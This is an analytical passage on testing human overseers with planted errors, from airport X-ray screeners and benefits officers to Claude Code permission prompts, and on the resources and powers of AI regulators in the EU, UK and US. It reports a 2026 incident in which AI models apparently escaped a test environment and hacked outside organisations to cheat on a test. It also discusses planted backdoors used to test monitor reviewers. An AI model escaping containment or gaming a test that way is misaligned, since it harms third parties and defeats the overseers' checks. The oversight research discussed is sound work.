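A reliability of 1 would mean that all the differences between screeners' scores were real, and 0 would mean they were all due to chance. On average, a screener had to see 125 inserted images to reach a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person tested, such as compulsory retraining.

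The number of images needed to measure each screener reliably rose as scores improved. Once most screeners were finding nearly every inserted threat, their scores differed too little to rank them. In the last six months, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 images per screener, more than any of them saw. The screeners may have become better at finding threats, or they may have come to recognise the stored images.

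The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored higher on the inserted images were also more likely to find these items, with the odds rising by nearly half for each standard deviation in score. But the screeners found only 79 per cent of the covert items, a smaller share than they found of the inserted images. The scores therefore seem better suited to comparing screeners, or one year with another, than to estimating how many real threats get through.

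Some inserted images are easier to spot because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on images from an airport. In about one image in six, the threat lined up badly with the objects around it, which made it easier to find. The effect was small, so without it the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent.

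A catch rate alone also rewards a screener who stops every bag. Hofer, in research that Zurich airport funded, recommends measures that also count false alarms. One of them is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. The benefits officer who clears 3 per cent of wrong flags and 3 per cent of correct ones has a d′ of zero, so this measure exposes her as the override rate could not. An assessor can calculate it only by planting correct cases as well as wrong ones, or by finding out which real cases were correct.

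An employer can weaken its own tests, as has happened in the United States. *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), testimony for Congress's audit office, reported that some airports had not submitted their threat-image data, including nearly a fifth of the lowest-risk airports in 2014. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening, also hired a contractor to repeat its covert tests at 40 airports. At most of them, screeners did worse in the contractor's tests than in those run by local staff. Early results suggested that the local staff had trouble keeping the tests secret.

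AI companies could test their own reviewers in this way. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, in the work of AI agents inside those companies. They cite as precedents airport screening and the rule that US clinical laboratories must process samples without being told the known results. Companies have begun to test the automated monitors that watch their agents, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

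### The same reviewers under two sets of conditions

Either a bad workload or a lack of skill can cause reviewers to have a low catch rate at work. Nussbaum's distinction suggests measuring the same reviewers twice, once in their ordinary conditions and once in conditions that let them use whatever skill they have. This proposal needs a trial before anyone relies on it.

The benefits agency could prepare 120 fictional wrong flags that resemble real mistakes and divide them at random into two sets of 60, so that neither set is likely to be much harder. Officers would review one set mixed in with their ordinary flags, with two minutes for each, the usual screen and the manager's table. They would review the other set in protected conditions, with as much time as they need, a full file including the weekly payroll and the claimant's payslips, and a written guarantee that nothing they decide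 will count against them.

Half the officers start with each arrangement, in case practice or tiredness affects the second round. The proportion of wrong flags should be the same in both arrangements, because people find a larger share of errors when errors are common. The catch rate in protected conditions then estimates the officers' internal capability to find this kind of error, and the catch rate at work estimates their combined capability.

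| Caught when protected | Caught at work | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 of 60 (90%) | 21 of 60 (35%) | They have the skill but not the conditions | Change the job |
| 54 of 60 (90%) | 52 of 60 (87%) | They have both, for errors of this kind | Keep testing, with new errors |
| 18 of 60 (30%) | 16 of 60 (27%) | They lack the skill, or nobody could do the task | Give the protected set to the best available experts |
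| 21 of 60 (35%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | Something is wrong with the test | Look for leaked answers, tiredness or confusing files |

A training course would waste money in the first row, and so would giving officers more time in the third, much as unlimited replays did not solve the physicians' difficulties in the heart-sound trial. If the experts then catch 55 of the 60 errors, the agency should train its officers or replace them. If the experts also fail, it should stop presenting human review as a safeguard against those errors.

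The first row doesn't show which condition to change, because the protected arrangement supplies several at once. The agency can find out by adding them to the ordinary job one at a time, then together. Suppose officers catch 24 of 60 when they get only the extra time, 23 when they get only the full file, and 51 when they get both. Officers need both the payroll in the file and the time to read it, so a manager who tried either change alone would conclude that it hardly helped.

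Fear of a penalty calls for a further step, since an officer who sees an error and confirms it anyway leaves the same record as one who never saw it. After the working round, an outside assessor could ask officers in confidence which of the planted flags they had thought were wrong. Suppose they name 40 of the 60 but cleared only 21. In the terms of the earlier formula,

P(corrected) = P(found) × P(changed | found) = 40/60 × 21/40 = 35%

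Officers may claim with hindsight to have noticed more than they did, so the assessor should ask about some correct flags as well.

A record of what each officer opened would help to explain the errors she didn't find. *Counting the Bandages* planted wrong figures in business documents and had a language model review them. The model corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked at a line exposing it, and all 16 misses came from reviews where it never looked at such a line. People, though, may well read the right line and still miss the error. The same kind of record would separate officers who never opened the payroll from those who opened it and misread it.

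*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science, varies the instructions instead. It plants one known error and compares the results of a neutral request with those of an explicit request to audit. An agency could use this as a third arrangement. If officers at their ordinary desks caught far more planted errors when told to look for mistakes, they already had the time and the file but weren't using them, and the manager should look at their motivation or how the agency had described the job.

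Aviation researchers already study how single working conditions affect performance. EU rules let a screener inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how performance changes over that period. The thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* investigates how time on the task affects detection. The comparison proposed here would extend this kind of study to the whole set of conditions an overseer works under.

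### Sampling error and rare harms

With 60 errors in each set, chance alone can't plausibly explain the gap between 90 and 35 per cent. The 95 per cent margin is

0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/60 + 0.35 × 0.65/60) = 0.55 ± 0.14

so the true gap probably lies between 41 and 69 percentage points. If officers had caught 54 and 48, the gap would be 10 points with a margin of 13, and the agency could not be sure that the conditions made any difference. The margin is also too narrow if a few officers account for most of the misses, because their errors are then not independent.

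These figures describe the office as a whole. If six officers share the two sets, each sees ten planted errors in each condition, which is far too few to judge an individual officer. If the airport figures applied here, an agency that planted one wrong flag a day would need about a working year before it could fairly send an officer for training on the basis of her score.

The comparison takes longer when errors are rare. Under the old fraud system, a third of the flags were wrong, so a set with 60 planted errors would need 120 correct flags. Checking all 180 at twenty minutes each would take 60 hours. Under the new system, 3 per cent are wrong, so a protected set with 60 errors would contain 2,000 flags and take 667 hours. The agency could save time by making errors more common in both sets, but it would then be testing officers who were more alert than usual.

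For severe harms, even a perfect score may not be enough evidence. If officers caught all 60 planted errors, then by the 3/q rule their true miss rate is probably below 5 per cent. Showing that they miss fewer than one in a thousand would take about 3,000 planted errors, all caught. The agency also can't plant a mistake that nobody has thought of. Before someone noticed the trouble with quarterly totals, no test would have included it, and officers might have scored 90 per cent while confirming every flag like the warehouse worker's. The agency therefore needs to audit real approvals as well as plant errors.

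### Reviewers who know, and people who could be hurt

People may behave differently when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues think such tests plausibly overstate how many real problems reviewers would catch. This affects the comparison between two conditions somewhat less than it affects a single score, because suspicion may raise both catch rates. Suspicion can still distort the comparison, since a hurried officer who expects planted cases may spend her few minutes looking for files that seem artificial.

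Keeping the tests entirely secret would be hard to justify and probably hard to sustain. The airport screeners knew that inserted images measured their performance but didn't know which bags would contain one. An agency could likewise announce the programme and explain what it will do with the results, keeping only the timing and content of the cases secret.

The strictest limit is that a planted flag must never be able to stop a real person's payments, so the agency needs fictional claimants and a reliable way to remove their files before any order goes out. Planted cases also take up officers' time. If an officer can do 24 proper checks a day and two go to fictional people, two real claimants miss out on a proper check. The agency could avoid this by shortening her queue, but it would then be testing her in slightly better conditions than usual.

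Officers also need protection from misuse of their scores. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. At the benefits agency, it would be unjust to discipline an officer for a low score at work if she does well in protected conditions. Threatening to do so would also undermine the protected condition, which depends on officers believing the guarantee.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

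A large experiment with a planted danger involved Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, the agent originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 per cent of these prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention.

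Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported in August that users approved 97 per cent of the prompts asking them to allow a command. Anthropic thought this suggested that many were approving by reflex, though it acknowledged that most prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands. If 97 per cent of the commands were safe, careful users would have approved about that many. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they clearly know how to refuse. But someone may reject a plan because she prefers a different one, which takes no skill at spotting danger.

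Anthropic also reported a test in which the correct response was known. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reported figures for where the two disagreed, so the remaining counts can be calculated.

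| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The sampling error on the human figure is small, about two percentage points either way. Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, commented on the announcement. He agreed that constant prompts wear people out, but pointed out that the check would still have let 11 per cent of the commands through.

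The experiment measured how often testers caught a dangerous command under one set of working conditions. It had no protected condition for comparison, so it can't show why they missed the rest. Some may not have read the prompt, some may have read it without recognising the danger, and some may have recognised the danger but not cared because the code wasn't theirs. The catch rates also don't show how many safe commands the testers or the automated check would have stopped.

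Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Repetition may have dulled their attention. But people who approve quickly may also get through more prompts, so the later group may have included more testers who were careless from the start. Either way, repetition doesn't explain why testers approved more than four in five of the dangerous commands early on.

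A second arm of the study could have helped show whether testers missed dangerous commands because they lacked the skill to recognise them or because of the conditions they worked in. Similar testers would see the same dangerous commands mixed with safe ones, but with no project to finish, and with time and an instruction to judge whether each command was dangerous. If they caught 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, the prompts and the working rhythm would be to blame, whereas a rate of 20 per cent would mean that many testers could never have done what the prompts required.

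### Asking the overseers

Questionnaires are cheaper than planted errors, and one is already based on the capabilities approach. The capability set for work questionnaire, which Femke Abma and colleagues in the Netherlands published in 2016, covers seven things people may value in a job, such as using their knowledge and skills or having a say in important decisions. For each one, workers report whether it matters to them, whether their job enables it and whether they achieve it. An agency could ask its officers the same three questions about catching wrong flags.

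| Matters to her | Job enables it | She achieves it | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Missing conditions |
| Yes | Yes | No | Missing skill, or an obstacle she hasn't noticed |
| No | Yes | No | Unwillingness |

The original questionnaire counts something as part of a worker's capability set only if she answers yes to all three questions. That is stricter than Nussbaum's definition, but the extra strictness does no harm here because catching errors is the officer's duty.

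The third question is the weakest, because an officer doesn't know about the errors she missed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants' confidence stayed about the same from task to task while their success at finding defects varied a good deal. An officer who confirmed the warehouse worker's flag in good faith would report that she was catching errors. The agency should answer that question with planted errors and audits.

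Officers can report more reliably on their conditions. They know whether they can reach an employer by telephone before the four o'clock cut-off and what happened to the last colleague who cleared a lot of flags, neither of which a catch rate would reveal. They may not tell their manager, though, so an outside body should collect the answers and report them only for groups large enough to keep individuals anonymous.

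## Regulators: expertise, legal powers, access and staff

Planted errors, audits and confidential questionnaires all depend on an agency that wants to know how well its officers are doing. If the benefits agency would rather not know, a regulator has to make it find out. The regulator needs people who understand fraud systems, a legal right to the agency's records, and enough staff to examine this agency as well as the others.

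### Can an institution have capabilities?

Nussbaum holds that capabilities belong first to individuals and only derivatively to groups, because her theory of justice treats each person as an end. If groups came first, a society could call a family or a nation capable while some of its members had no real opportunities. Calling a regulator capable doesn't carry that risk, since nobody thinks society owes a regulator a flourishing life. As with the benefits officer, "capable" describes what the regulator can do for other people.

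A regulator can have internal capabilities only if an institution can know how to do something, but a modest account of that knowledge is enough. A regulator's internal capability consists of its staff's trained abilities and the routines that apply those abilities to the right problems. The routines matter because a regulator may employ an excellent security engineer but assign her to copyright complaints.

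Institutions can gain and lose skill more quickly than people. The benefits officer needed eleven years to learn her job, but a regulator could acquire her skill in a day by hiring her and lose it the day she resigned. Its budget, pay scales and recruitment rules are external conditions, yet they largely determine what expertise it has. Nussbaum's distinction between internal capabilities and external conditions is therefore even less sharp for institutions than for people.

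A regulator needs both the right kinds of expertise and enough people who have it. One good evaluator may be enough to recognise a dangerous flaw in an AI model, but the number of models the regulator can examine depends on how many evaluators it can pay. Headcount is therefore a condition for using the skill, as time was for the officer. The other conditions are jurisdiction over the company and what it is doing, legal powers, access to models and records, and independence from companies and from politicians who might prefer inaction.

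As with the officer, an assessor has to specify which action the regulator is supposed to be able to take. A regulator may be able to read a company's safety report but not test the model it describes, or test the model but not order the company to withdraw it.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and underlie most chatbots and agents. Companies that provide these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the office's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that before that date the office could engage with companies informally but could not compel them to do anything.

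In Brune's notation, the office spent that year with ability but no opportunity (C ∧ ¬O). It still had some influence. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that 27 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed the office's voluntary code of practice by mid-September 2025. Meta never signed, and the office could not make Meta explain how it met its duties. The delay gave the office time to recruit, and its staff grew from more than 125 in the autumn of 2025 to 145 by the following July.

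Under its new powers, the office can first demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert about a serious risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that may include source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

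The office used the first of these powers within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates its first formal requests to 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and says the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright.

Few people are available to read the answers. In July, Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A Commission official gave Soares (2026) a figure of 38, and 34 for the team that handles regulation and compliance (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A *New York Times* report from September, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), put the safety unit at about 40.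 The figures of 36, 38 and 40 probably describe the same unit at slightly different dates.

If the unit's 38 people divided their time equally among 30 companies, each company would get little more than one person. If they concentrated on the five companies with the most capable models, each would get seven or eight. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that pressed the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should do the latter.

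The unit's expertise seems less of a problem than its size. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the European Parliament that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit can also call on the 60 members of the scientific panel. But cybersecurity specialists may not be able to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so an assessor would have to assess the unit's expertise on each kind of risk separately.

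The Associated Press, in ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), reported at the end of July that the office was expanding by 38 people, but Soares describes these posts as a proposal that depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if the posts are funded, the new staff will have more to do than evaluate models, because the office now also supervises AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. A legislature can reduce what a regulator is able to do in practice by adding to its responsibilities.

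### Harm before release

An incident in July 2026 exposed a gap that hiring more staff would not close. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test they were taking. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during testing.

The AI Act generally exempts testing that a company does before it releases a model, so the *New York Times* described the Hugging Face breach as falling into a murky area for enforcement. The EU AI Office still asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews reporting, says the office did so after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies.

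The Act requires providers of the most capable models to address the risk of losing control of them, and the Commission can argue that it would be strange if this duty ignored a provider's own laboratory. But a company could argue that the legislature chose not to regulate research. If the company is right, the office could have 400 evaluators and the power to fine Alphabet €9 billion and still be unable to act on this kind of harm. The test would then give different results for the same office, which mainly lacks staff to check models on sale but may lack jurisdiction to check models in the laboratory.

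Independence is harder to assess. The AI Office belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. According to the *New York Times* report, the commissioners had not decided whether to tighten AI regulation, given how it might hurt Europe if other countries did not follow. An evaluator in the safety unit might prove that a model is dangerous and then wait for politicians to decide whether acting on the finding is worth a trade dispute. Her position would resemble that of the naviHealth case managers, whose careful recommendations went to a physician who might not act on them.

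### National authorities

A national authority, rather than the AI Office, would normally supervise the benefits agency's fraud system. The AI Act gives the benefits officer a right to authority and support, but that right does little for her if nobody checks that she has them. Her ability to oversee the system therefore depends partly on whether the national regulator has the expertise, legal powers, access and staff to check.

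Article 70 of the Act requires each member state to give its authorities adequate money, technical resources and staff, and to let them work independently. The authorities must have enough permanently available staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks. States must also report to the Commission every two years on whether these resources are adequate. The article covers both skill and the conditions for using it. Its requirement for enough staff also addresses workload, which the Act's rules on individual overseers don't mention.

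EU states had until August 2025 to designate their AI Act authorities. A year later, the European Commission still warned in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement would depend on states properly designating these authorities and giving them adequate resources. The notice doesn't include the number of states that had fallen short, but the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems partly because authorities weren't ready.

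The postponement gives the authorities more than a year to hire before they have to supervise systems like the benefits agency's. Whether they use that time will depend on finance ministries. Article 70 makes the state responsible for providing adequate resources, which seems right because an authority can't set its own budget. A court or the Commission would still have to decide what "adequate" means for a country with a few dozen high-risk systems and for one with thousands.

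### Four British bodies

Britain has no general AI regulator. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 regulators whose work involves AI. Three of them gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026: the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom). The table shows their evidence, taken from an uncorrected transcript, alongside figures Transformer reported for the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

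| Body | What it covers | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| EHRC | Equality and human rights | £17.1 million a year |
| ICO | Any use of personal data, across the whole economy | No figure given; it must choose its priorities |
| Ofcom | Communications, including about 150,000 online services | About 100 technologists and 60 AI specialists |
| AISI | Advanced AI models | About 250 staff, 90 of them technical (August 2025) |

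The EHRC comes closest to having powers without the means to use them. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) that it lacked capacity more than powers to deal with biased systems. It has strong powers to gather evidence, and can examine the data behind a system that seems to discriminate. But its budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to meet its legal duties. Stephenson called this a 35 per cent cut, meaning the budget now buys about what £11 million bought in 2012.

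Stephenson also gave an example similar to the warehouse worker's. The tax authority had tried to find people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country, but in 63 per cent of cases the claimants had not permanently left. Some had probably flown out and come home over the Irish land border, where nothing recorded their return. She named social security as a field where the EHRC could do more with more money.

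Ofcom has more specialists, but if its 60 divided the online services among themselves, each would have 2,500 to watch. The ICO's difficulty is the wide range of work it has to cover. Its witness, William Malcolm, said it works within its budget and focuses on where it can have the most impact. It is also gaining powers to compel witnesses and to require technical reports written by an outside expert at the company's expense.

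Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, asked whether any of the three regulators could refuse approval for a new AI product, as a medicines regulator can. Stephenson and Malcolm said theirs could not, though companies must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data. Computer Weekly reports that Ofcom cannot either. All three mostly act after a product is in use.

AISI, by contrast, has hired from DeepMind and OpenAI, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, compares its methods to those of a start-up. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AISI assesses models before release and helps developers reduce the risks (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). But no statute requires companies to give AISI their models or act on its findings.

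AISI can therefore examine unreleased models, which the AI Office may be unable to demand, but like Sen's disabled woman with her volunteers, it depends on others' willingness to help. Its tests are valuable while companies cooperate, but an assessor should record that a company could withdraw a model from testing just when the results looked worst.

The two kinds of body could make up for each other's weaknesses. The results below apply the earlier formula for correcting a wrong flag to invented figures for dangerous flaws in AI models.

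| Arrangement | Flaws found | Share of those corrected | Flaws corrected overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert institute without powers | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Regulator with powers but few experts | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| The institute finds flaws and the regulator acts on them | 80% | 80% | 64% |

Narayan said that AISI often talks to Ofcom, which is a start. But the combined figure rests on the assumptions that AISI is allowed to pass on what it learns and that the flaw falls within the regulator's remit. Ofcom's online safety powers cover search services, pornography sites and services where users share content with each other. In February, those powers did not cover chatbots that did none of these things, and the government was seeking powers to close the gap. If AISI discovered that such a chatbot was dangerous, it might have no regulator to tell.

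The committee's September 2026 report recommended giving these bodies the missing powers. According to Crick's summary, the committee wanted AISI to have statutory powers and developers to be required to submit powerful models for evaluation. It also called for an independent oversight body, prior approval for high-risk systems, and a ban on developing systems that risk very serious and widespread harm. The government made no commitments by its deadline. In February, Narayan had called the existing combination of testing before release and enforcement afterwards "an appropriate starting position".

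### The United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests advanced models for the federal government. Like AISI, it has depended on agreements with companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders in September that such voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked Congress to require independent audits and government-set safety standards.

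By December, three major bills had been proposed, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both would leave the testing to independent organisations.

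The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are released or used internally. This would give the government legally secure access, which AISI doesn't have. It might not have prevented the July incident, though, because OpenAI's models escaped during a test. Since a test can itself be dangerous, the evaluators would also need authority over how companies run their tests.

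The draft would let CAISI require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". CAISI would then need a way to distinguish meaningful oversight from merely signing off. If it counted only how many people had to approve an AI system's work, a company could comply by using reviewers who had 72 seconds for each file, like the physician at the insurer.

Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest weakness. The Commerce Department might have the emergency power before it has evaluators who could say when to use it, which could lead it to stop a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. The order was the opposite in the AI Office's first year, when expertise came before power.

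The White House has acted without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releases, and a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The administration's measures may protect people now, but a later administration could drop them more easily than Congress could repeal a law, so they are less secure in Wolff and De-Shalit's sense.

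### Priorities and deterrence

A regulator doesn't have to examine everything. Tax authorities audit a small share of returns and still collect most of the tax, so judging the AI Office by its number of staff per company may seem unfair.

The comparison has some force, because regulators can deter in a way the benefits officer can't. The fraud system makes the same mistakes however many of its flags she checks. A company may behave better because it could face an investigation. Suppose it would save G by skipping a safety test, and expects a fine of F if the regulator finds out, which happens with probability p. Skipping the test doesn't pay when

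pF > G

If the company's turnover is €10 billion, the maximum EU fine is €300 million. If skipping the test would save it €30 million, a 10 per cent chance of the maximum fine would cancel the gain. But if the company expects a fine of a tenth of the maximum, discovery would have to be certain to cancel the gain. A separate Senate bill from September, which Mills describes, would allow penalties of up to $250,000 a day for each violation. A violation that lasted a year could cost up to about $91 million.

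A small staff can achieve a lot if the penalties are large and the regulator is willing to impose them. Christoph gives the example of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The Commission imposed no fines under its early proceedings in the first year, but its requests for information led platforms to take the law more seriously. A regulator that never fines anyone, like a reviewer who never overrides a decision, might be overseeing well-behaved companies or might be unable to act.

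Deterrence works best on shortcuts that a company knows it is taking, and less well on flaws that the company doesn't know how to find. The probability p also depends on expertise, since a regulator that can't recognise an inadequate safety test won't discover that a company used one.

### Delegation

Regulators can also use outside expertise, so they don't need to be able to test models themselves. The AI Office may appoint experts, the ICO will be able to order technical reports, and two of the American bills rely on independent testers.

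A regulator that delegates testing still needs enough expertise to judge the tester's work. Suppose a company pays an auditor to check a model for dangerous knowledge of chemistry, and the auditor asks only questions that the company has trained the model to refuse. The auditor would accurately report that the model refused, which would be reassuring even though the model might have answered if the questions had been rephrased. A regulator without a chemist would accept the report, when one good chemist might have noticed that the auditor never tried rephrasing. Delegation reduces the expertise a regulator needs but doesn't eliminate it, so a regulator with no relevant experts can't safely delegate either.

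The arrangement also affects the auditor's independence. If the company chooses the auditor, an auditor who finds many problems may not get the next contract, a penalty similar to the one the officer faces from the monthly table. A regulator can reduce that pressure by choosing the auditor itself and billing the company.

### Experts from the industry

Much of the expertise that regulators need is inside the companies they regulate. CFG's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces* praised AISI's forerunner for hiring, in less than three months, people with more than 50 years' combined experience at leading AI companies. Simon Möller joined the AI Office's safety unit from Google. Recruiting from these companies builds a regulator's internal capability but may weaken its independence, one of the external conditions for using that capability.

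The worry is more about bias than bribery. Someone who has spent years at a company may share its view of which risks are serious, have friends there, still own its shares or hope to return. Transformer found AI Office posts advertised at between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at leading companies can easily earn more than a million. This gap gives a young evaluator who might one day want a company job a reason to avoid making enemies there.

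None of this shows that any particular recruit is biased, and a former employee may know best where a company hides its problems. A regulator that refused to hire from industry would be unable to follow what companies tell it and would have to take their word. Rules on shareholdings and waiting periods before staff return to a company they supervised seem better than a hiring ban, although long waiting periods might put off good applicants. The AI Office's safety unit also recruited from Oxford University and AISI.

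The EU's hiring practices make it harder for the AI Office to recruit. Staff must be EU citizens, the office is under pressure to balance nationalities, and hiring takes months, during which some candidates take other jobs. AISI accepts people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles and can pay more than the usual civil service rates. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, even though AISI had no legal powers and the AI Office would soon have them.

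### What wider powers cost

A regulator can't protect people with a power it lacks, but that alone isn't enough reason for a legislature to grant it. A body that must approve products in advance will delay some good ones and reject others by mistake. A regulator with access to a model's source code becomes another target for thieves. Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's witness, thought it was an open question whether AI is more like pharmaceuticals, which need their own regulator, or electricity, whose many uses can be left to each industry's regulator.

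Prior approval also needs many staff. Suppose a regulator with 38 evaluators forms six teams, and each team needs six weeks to examine a model properly. Allowing for holidays, they can examine about 48 models a year. If the law requires approval for 200 a year, the regulator must either hold products back for years or cut each examination from thirty working days to about seven, which is too short to do it properly. Companies could still tell customers that a regulator had approved their models, just as the insurer could say that a doctor had approved its letters.

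The regulator could reduce this burden with a narrower power, requiring approval only for the 48 models that could do the most harm and acting on the rest after release. It would need enough information about all 200 to choose those 48 well, so a power to demand documents is usually worth having before a power to forbid releases.

The capability test can show which harms a body is able to prevent, but not whether preventing them is worth the delay and expense. That is a political choice, and a government could reasonably decide against prior approval. If it does, it should describe AISI's tests as advice to developers rather than as a check that a dangerous model would have to pass.
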